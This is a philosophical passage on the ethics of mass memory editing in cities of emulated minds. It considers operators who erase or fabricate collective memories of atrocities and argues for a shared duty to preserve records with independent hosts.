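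An operator who ran a whole city of emulations could make every resident forget an atrocity. Suppose the operator's guards kill a hundred residents. The operator then pauses the city, erases the killings from every mind, and changes the photographs and records to match. Under ordinary censorship, if even one resident in 10,000 remembered the killings, a city of a million would have 100 people who could tell the others, but after the edit it would have none.

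Bublitz and Dresler's claim about individual erasure does not support erasing a community's memory, because it assumes that other people and records still preserve the event. Nakazawa and colleagues similarly would let most individuals alter their own memories, but they condemn any technology that would wipe out the collective memory of a war. They see subliminal messages and school education as partial precedents for such technology, though neither is nearly as thorough.

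The operator could also implant memories of a massacre that never happened. A million residents would sincerely describe it, but their accounts would all come from the operator, just as the thousand copies' accounts all came from one witness. An outsider might still take the residents' agreement as overwhelming proof.

Mass editing could also make atrocities easier to repeat. First Things raises the possibility of keeping soldiers from remembering the horrors of battle so that they fight again without hesitation. A commander of emulated soldiers could restore them all to an earlier state after every massacre, so that they would not hesitate the next time and could not testify against him.

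Emulated communities have the same reasons to remember as a human city, but the duty differs in what it requires and who has it. Human communities can rely partly on many people remembering independently, whereas emulated communities would need to create that independence by keeping records and snapshots with several hosts, so that no single operator controls them all. Outsiders would share the duty, because the residents might be unable to discover that they had forgotten anything.

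Rieff's argument is strongest when the residents want to forget. Suppose that after a civil war, 90% of an emulated city votes to erase the war from everyone's memory. The erasure would remove the grievances more completely than any edict could. But the other 10% may include parents who want to remember how their children died, and the majority's vote isn't their consent. If they kept their memories and the rest forgot, their neighbours might think they were lying.

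Even if the vote were unanimous, the city would forget how the war began and might start another in the same way. The residents could reduce that risk by leaving a sealed history with outsiders, who would open it if the old quarrel returned. Those outsiders would have to recognise the early signs of a war that nobody in the city remembered.
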